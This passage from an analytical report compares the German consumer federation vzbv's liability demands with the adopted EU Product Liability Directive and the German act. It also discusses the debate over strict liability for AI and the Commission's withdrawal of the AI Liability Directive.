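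A fund would ease the fear of ruinous claims, because many companies could share the cost of a defect that none of them could have foreseen. But it would give each manufacturer less reason to look for hidden dangers. vzbv's own 2022 paper cites a study that supports this concern. It found that fatal accidents rose by up to 10% in parts of North America that had replaced liability for road accidents with an insurance scheme. Driving and software development are very different, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in software. Contributions that depend on a company's safety record could reduce the problem.

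Methmann did not say who would pay into this fund, or whether consumers would first have to lose a lawsuit against the manufacturer. If they did, the visitor would have to pay for a trial just to establish that the manufacturer was not liable.

### Sellers that nobody can reach

Consumers can also go uncompensated when they cannot find the company responsible. Methmann describes people who suffered severe burns from heated insoles bought on Amazon and Shein. Neither they nor their lawyers could reach the sellers in China or identify the manufacturers. In another case, a massage gun apparently exploded and set a flat on fire, causing about 60,000 euros of damage. The owner did not know who had made the massage gun and had no household insurance.

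vzbv wanted online marketplaces to pay in such cases, whether or not they present themselves as the seller. The directive does not go that far. A marketplace is liable under Article 8(4) only if all of the following apply:

- An average consumer would believe that the product comes from the marketplace itself or from a trader under its control.
- The injured person cannot identify a liable company in the EU and asks the marketplace to name one.
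- The marketplace fails to name such a company, or its own supplier, within one month.

A marketplace that clearly labels the product as coming from an independent seller can therefore avoid liability under this rule. It may still be liable if it handles the goods. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU and has neither an importer nor an authorised representative in the EU, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a company that offers at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods. The rule could apply to a future accident like the one with the insoles if Amazon stored and dispatched the product for the seller, but not if the seller posted it directly from China.

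Authorised representatives are a weak point in this system. Methmann reports that the named representative often does not really exist. A letterbox company could leave the injured person with a worthless claim and let the fulfilment provider argue that someone else is responsible. vzbv therefore wants representatives to be certified, reachable throughout the product's life and financially able to pay compensation. If experience shows a need, Methmann also proposed a fund for cases where the seller cannot be reached. Its model would be the fund that protects German package travellers when a tour operator fails. Another option was to use a customs handling fee that marketplaces would collect.

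### vzbv's demands and the adopted text

The table compares vzbv's demands of December 2022 with the directive. It omits the reversal of the burden of proof, which vzbv also failed to obtain.

| Subject | vzbv's demand | Adopted directive | Did vzbv get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Keep it in the definition of a product | Covers software, except non-commercial open-source software | Yes |
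| Defect | Include products that do not behave as people may expect | Depends on safety alone | No |
| Cyberattacks | Name foreseeable misuse by third parties as a criterion | Names cybersecurity rules; a third party's act does not reduce liability | Partly |
| Theft | Compensate for stolen property and data | Covers only damage, destruction and corruption | No |
| Compliance defence | Delete it | Keeps it | No |
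| Development-risk defence | Delete it | Keeps it, with a limited option for member states to exclude it | No |
| Marketplaces | Liability whenever no other responsible company is within reach | Liability only if the marketplace appears to be the supplier and names nobody in time | Partly |
| Choice of defendant | Let consumers choose any company in the supply chain | Several companies can be liable together, but dealers only as a last resort | Partly |
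| Private users who modify a product | Exempt them from liability | Applies only to people who then supply the product or put it into service commercially | Yes |
| Time limits | The product's lifetime, and at least 20 years | Three years from when the person knew or should have known the facts; claims expire after ten years, or 25 for injuries that emerge late | Only for late injuries |
| Representative actions | List the directive in the annex to the EU law on such actions | References to the 1985 directive, which the annex lists, count as references to the new one | Yes, in effect |

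Claims against a manufacturer under the directive normally expire after 10 years, but people who could not sue earlier because their injury took years to appear, as some cancers do, have 25 years. The Commission's draft had allowed them only 15. In vzbv's example, the clay tiles on the Müllers' roof, which normally last 60 to 80 years, become porous after 16 because of a manufacturing fault, and falling pieces seriously injure children on the pavement. The children's claims expired six years before the accident, and the 25-year limit does not help them because their injuries appeared immediately.

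### The German act

The Bundestag passed the new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026. The governing coalition then presented it in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* as part of a series of improvements in consumer protection. According to Januschewsky, the Federal Law Gazette published the act on 27 October, which left companies six weeks to prepare for 9 December.

The Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have applied the new rules to products placed on the market from about a year after the directive entered into force. The adopted text allowed two years, and Germany used nearly all of that time. Austria was later still; on 4 December 2026, Januschewsky found only a ministry draft on the Austrian parliament's website, with no government bill or vote.

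## Strict liability for AI and the withdrawn directive

If a nursing robot without any defect drops a patient, the patient has no product liability claim. vzbv wanted the AI Liability Directive to cover such cases through strict liability for risk.

vzbv's *Achtung Haftung!* (2022) calls for strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*) in its German heading, though the English version is less clear on this point.

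### From opaque software to cars and dogs

vzbv starts from the premise that people harmed by an AI system usually cannot see how it works, for which it cites an expert opinion that Mario Martini wrote for it in 2018. They therefore struggle to show what the provider did wrong.

Its second premise is that some risk remains however careful everyone is. A nursing robot can injure or kill a patient, and facial recognition can identify the wrong person. vzbv adds that self-learning systems can develop a "life of their own", much like animals, which people can only partly control. Since the law already makes keepers of cars and animals liable for such remaining risks, vzbv concludes that it should treat AI the same way.

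The two premises support different remedies. If the problem is that outsiders cannot see into the system, disclosing evidence or reversing the burden of proof would address it. Only the second premise requires strict liability, because it concerns harm that may involve no fault or defect.

vzbv also makes an economic argument, based on George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. If injured customers never obtain compensation, a careless provider saves the cost of precautions and can undercut a careful one. Customers who cannot tell the two apart stop trusting both, and in the worst case the market fails.

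vzbv therefore demanded "strict liability for (especially high-risk) AI use cases, coupled with mandatory insurance". This gave priority to high-risk uses without excluding others. A provider or professional user would be liable if a system, used as intended, caused damage typical of that kind of system. vzbv also wanted to rule out the development-risk defence for all AI systems, although that defence concerns undiscoverable defects and so has little relevance to liability that requires no defect.

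The paper does not explain how the insurance would work. The insurance would presumably serve the same purpose as car insurance, which pays the victim even if the driver has no money. Without it, a small AI company could be unable to compensate the victims of a serious accident.

vzbv could point to a model, the European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020. An earlier fact sheet by Voss (2020), the German member of the European Parliament who steered that resolution, sets out his draft. Operators of high-risk systems would have needed insurance and could have escaped liability only in cases of force majeure, such as a natural disaster. For other systems, the operator would have been liable only for fault, but courts would have presumed the fault unless the operator proved otherwise. vzbv's wording goes further, since it does not confine strict liability to high-risk systems.

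### What harm is typical of AI?

Everyone knows what cars and dogs typically do to people. The comparison below applies vzbv's test to several AI systems.

| Source of the risk | Typical harm | What the injured person would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Car | A collision | The car caused the injury |
| Dog | A bite | The dog caused the injury |
| Nursing robot | A fall or a blow | The robot caused the injury |
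| Facial recognition in a shop | A false accusation of theft | The system produced the match, and the match was wrong |
| An insurer's fraud software | The refusal of an honest claim | The software led to the refusal, and the claim was honest |
| General-purpose chatbot | Varies with the use | The harm is typical of a chatbot at all |

The analogy works well for the nursing robot, whose accidents are as visible as a dog bite, but less well for software that makes decisions about people. Fraud software is supposed to stop some payments, so a refusal is harmful only if it was wrong. A court would have to examine the decision itself, which brings back much of the dispute over defects that strict liability is meant to avoid. "Typical harm" could also mean almost anything for a chatbot that helps with both tax returns and medical questions.

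Under strict liability, the claimant would also have to prove that the AI caused the harm. The dark-skinned insurance customer in vzbv's example might still not know that software had assessed her report. So vzbv's main demand would help people with physical injuries, who can often rely on product liability already, more than victims of hidden discrimination, who cannot rely on it.

Lawmakers could narrow the problem by listing particular uses and the harm they typically cause, such as false matches by facial recognition. They would also have to decide who pays. A car has one keeper, but vzbv names both the provider and the professional user without dividing the liability between them. If a nursing home and the robot's manufacturer both had to insure against the same fall, the residents would probably bear part of the extra cost.

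vzbv's restriction to providers and professional users does answer one objection. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), argues that strict liability for everyone who uses a high-risk system, including people without expertise, may be disproportionate. A self-employed carer who brought a nursing robot to work would still be liable, however little the carer knew about robotics.

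### The Commission and industry reply

According to vzbv, the European Commission justified choosing the least intrusive tool, the rebuttable presumption, mainly on the grounds that the market was still developing, even though all respondents to its consultation except larger companies favoured strict liability. The Austrian chamber of labour (Arbeiterkammer) notes in *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* that the proposal left the decision on strict liability and compulsory insurance for later, and a review was due within five years.

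Waiting makes sense if the early years show how often AI causes uncompensated harm. But if vzbv was right that consumers could hardly use the directive, few would have sued, and reviewers might have wrongly concluded from the small number of lawsuits that AI caused little harm.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, set out its objections two years before the proposal. *Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2020) argues that liability should depend on how dangerous a thing is, whatever technology it uses. A car's keeper, for example, is liable whether the car runs on petrol, diesel or electricity. On this view, it would be odd to hold a nursing home strictly liable for a lifting robot with AI but not for an equally dangerous lift without it. Bitkom also thought that existing traffic and aviation laws adequately covered the risks of autonomous cars and drones, and that expensive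 compulsory insurance could deter operators from using new technology.

Bitkom partly agrees with vzbv. It accepts that a system can behave in opaque and unpredictable ways when it continues to learn without the manufacturer's control, which is the case vzbv compares to an animal. If lawmakers did introduce strict liability for high-risk uses, Bitkom wanted them to define its scope narrowly and justify each use. A nursing robot that continues to learn would be a strong candidate for strict liability, since traffic and aviation laws do not cover accidents in a patient's bedroom.

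Bitkom's most serious argument is that AI can prevent human mistakes. A robot might drop fewer patients than human carers do. But if a nursing home has to pay for every fall the robot causes, and for falls caused by its staff only when the staff were careless, it may still prefer human carers. vzbv does not address this problem.

Bitkom (2022) welcomed the absence of strict liability from the Commission's proposal because companies could then limit their liability by acting responsibly. Strict liability also rewards care, since a company that prevents accidents has less to pay. If a sensor costs 10,000 euros and prevents an expected 15,000 euros of damage, a strictly liable company has reason to buy it. Under fault-based liability, the company has that reason only if a court is likely to notice the missing sensor and judge its absence careless. A court is less likely to notice such an omission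 in technology that outsiders cannot inspect, which is an argument for vzbv's position.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI) opposed even the Commission's milder proposal. BDI expected fear of liability to make companies do more than the AI Act requires and innovate less. It also objected to changes in national civil law, particularly to the rules of evidence and the new right to request information before suing. The warning about excessive compliance applies more to the Commission's proposal than to vzbv's demand. Under the proposal, a breach of the AI Act could count as fault, which gives companies a reason to document everything. Under strict liability, they would have to pay even if their documentation were perfect.

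### Does liability create trust?

vzbv replied that AI can succeed only if people trust it. If politicians and manufacturers trust the technology so little that they set lower liability requirements for it than for other products, it argued, they cannot expect the public to trust it more. This overstates the difference, since the Commission's parallel draft on product liability covered AI as well. But the Commission did cite the needs of a young market as a reason for leaving victims with part of the risk, and vzbv could fairly ask why they should carry it.

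The evidence for an effect on trust is weak. vzbv's *EU-Verbraucheragenda 2030* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 92% of respondents wanted clear regulation of AI, for example to protect them from manipulation. About half had already used AI applications and three in ten used them regularly, so the lack of special liability rules had not kept them away. Bitkom's evidence for the opposite claim, that stricter liability would slow the spread of AI, is also weak. In its 2020 survey, only 9.4% of companies used AI and 64% were not considering it, but these figures do not show that liability was the reason.

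### What vzbv wanted to keep

Although vzbv criticised the proposal, it did not want the Commission to abandon it. It valued the proposal's coverage of non-material harm, such as discrimination, which product liability excludes. According to Frattone, product liability also excludes infringements of personality rights and purely financial losses. For example, a shop's facial recognition system may wrongly identify a customer as a thief, or a bank's software may wrongly deny someone a loan. The proposal would have helped people claim compensation for such harms where national law allowed it.

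The withdrawn directive would also have helped when a manufacturer escaped product liability through the development-risk defence. The injured person can then still bring a fault-based claim under national law, and Frattone considers the proposal's help with evidence particularly valuable in that situation.

The directive excluded cases in which a human makes the final decision, which reduced this benefit. Frattone thinks the courts could have limited this effect. In its *Schufa Holding* judgment, which concerned profiling, the EU's Court of Justice offered a basis for arguing that a decision largely shaped by an AI recommendation is not really a human assessment. The directive would then still have covered a case in which an insurance clerk routinely followed the fraud software.

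vzbv also urged lawmakers to keep the article on representative actions. An association that collects hundreds of refusals can look for a pattern that no single customer would see, and can spread the cost of one expert over all of them.

After the withdrawal, member states can still adopt stricter national rules, a freedom vzbv had also welcomed, because the Product Liability Directive restricts only rules on liability for defects. The Bundestag could, for instance, introduce strict liability for nursing robots, although no EU law now requires it to.

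### How the proposal ended

The proposal still appeared to be moving forward in the second half of 2024. In July the Commission updated it to match the final AI Act. A study for the European Parliament, published on 19 September, recommended extending it to general-purpose AI and other software. According to the European Parliament's history of the file, the study also discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, which was closer to vzbv's position than anything the Commission had proposed.

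Opposition grew that winter. On 11 December 2024 BDI sent a five-page statement to four German ministries. It wanted the German government to press in the Council for an end to the negotiations, according to BDI's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024). On 29 January 2025, in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), twelve other industry associations asked for the proposal's withdrawal. They wanted the EU to test the new product liability rules in practice first, and feared that the proposal would disturb contracts that divide liability between companies.

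It was reasonable to see how the product liability rules worked before adding to them, but those rules do not cover discrimination, so experience with them cannot show how to help its victims. The associations also claimed that the Parliament's research service had confirmed there was no evidence of a clear legal gap. By their own account, the service had found that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the proposal would interact with other laws, which is a much weaker finding.

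The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, which it adopted on 11 February and presented to the Parliament the next day, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. In the full explanation, which the law firm Reed Smith quotes in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability*, the Commission added that it would consider another proposal or a different approach.

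The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects already looked poor.

Voss, by then the Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, called the decision a "disaster for European companies and citizens alike", according to heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive*. He expected legal uncertainty that would benefit only the largest technology companies. Bitkom was satisfied because it considered the AI Act and the product liability rules sufficient.

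The Parliament was split. Voss still planned to present a draft report in June 2025 and hold a final vote in February 2026. In May, however, the consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Some members of the consumer protection committee had wanted to continue. The member states had not agreed on a position either, although Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing.

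The Commission's forecast of "no foreseeable agreement" was therefore plausible, but the Commission made it before the Parliament or the Council had voted. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. The Parliament's history of the file lists no successor.

### The open letter and vzbv's silence

On 7 April 2025, six organisations asked the Commission to immediately start work on new liability rules for AI. They were BEUC (the European consumer organisation to which vzbv belongs), ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, CDT Europe, Enforce and Mozilla (BEUC, *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal*, 2025).

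CDT Europe's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025) concedes that the old proposal needed improvement and asks for at least some form of no-fault liability. It points out that product liability does not cover banks, insurers or public authorities that use another company's AI, although an injured person would naturally turn to them first. One of its examples is a risk assessment system that wrongly deprives someone of welfare benefits.

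The six organisations also argue in their letter that liability rules, unlike the AI Act, cost companies nothing before they bring a system to market. Companies would not have to pay for formal approval, but those facing strict liability would probably have to buy insurance or set money aside before their first sale. The organisations also promised one harmonised regime in place of 27 national ones. The withdrawn proposal would not have achieved this, since it left the grounds for liability to national law.

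vzbv did not sign the letter separately and does not appear to have published a reaction of its own to the withdrawal. BEUC's criticism is close to what vzbv wrote in 2022, but it does not show what vzbv thought in 2025.

vzbv's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register is better evidence of its position. vzbv's *Verbraucherfreundliche Haftung für Künstliche Intelligenz sicherstellen* (2024) calls for "genuine" strict liability for risk, a burden of proof on providers and users of AI, and procedures for obtaining evidence that consumers can actually use. The entry was active from 27 June 2024 to 24 June 2026, so vzbv still listed strict liability as a demand more than eight months after the formal withdrawal. The wording was the same as in vzbv's December 2024 version, before the announcement.

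The register does not record why the entry ended. vzbv updated its broader entry, *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024), on the same day, so it may have been reorganising its entries. Methmann did not ask for strict liability for AI when he gave evidence on the German Product Liability Act in April 2026, while the demand was still in the register. His proposed fund for victims of undiscoverable defects would have covered part of the same gap.

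### From injuries to unfair business practices

vzbv also raised the problem of proof in the law on unfair practices. The digital policy chapter of its May 2025 consumer agenda does not mention the AI Liability Directive, but the agenda warns that violations inside automated, personalised systems are becoming harder to detect and prove. If a consumer or an association presents a plausible suspicion of an unfair practice, vzbv wants the company to explain the practice and prove that it is lawful. If the company fails to do so, vzbv wants the law to presume that the practice was unfair.

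Suppose a shopping app recognises when customers are tired and then shows them overpriced offers. Under vzbv's proposal, the company would have to explain how the personalisation works. Once a violation was established, the law would also presume that the violation had caused the customer's purchase. Both measures would make it easier to prove a claim for damages, but the company would still be liable only if it had broken the law.

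vzbv has also lobbied on the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU law meant to adapt consumer protection to digital markets. It published a 69-page position paper, *Verbraucherrecht digital fair* (2025), in October 2025, and updated its register entry on the act, *Verbraucher(vertrags)rechte digital fair gestalten* (2024), in August 2026.

AI agents that negotiate and conclude contracts for consumers could repeat the smart fridge's mistake on a much larger scale and with more expensive goods. Product liability does not cover the cost of an unwanted purchase. Strict liability might, because such a purchase is fairly obviously a typical harm of a purchasing agent, but lawmakers would have to extend it to purely financial losses.

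vzbv's call for tenders *Gutachten KI-Kaufagenten* (2026) sought an expert opinion on how national or EU law could regulate AI purchasing agents to protect consumers and encourage innovation. The call does not mention liability. The opinion was due on 1 November 2026, but vzbv does not appear to have published it yet.
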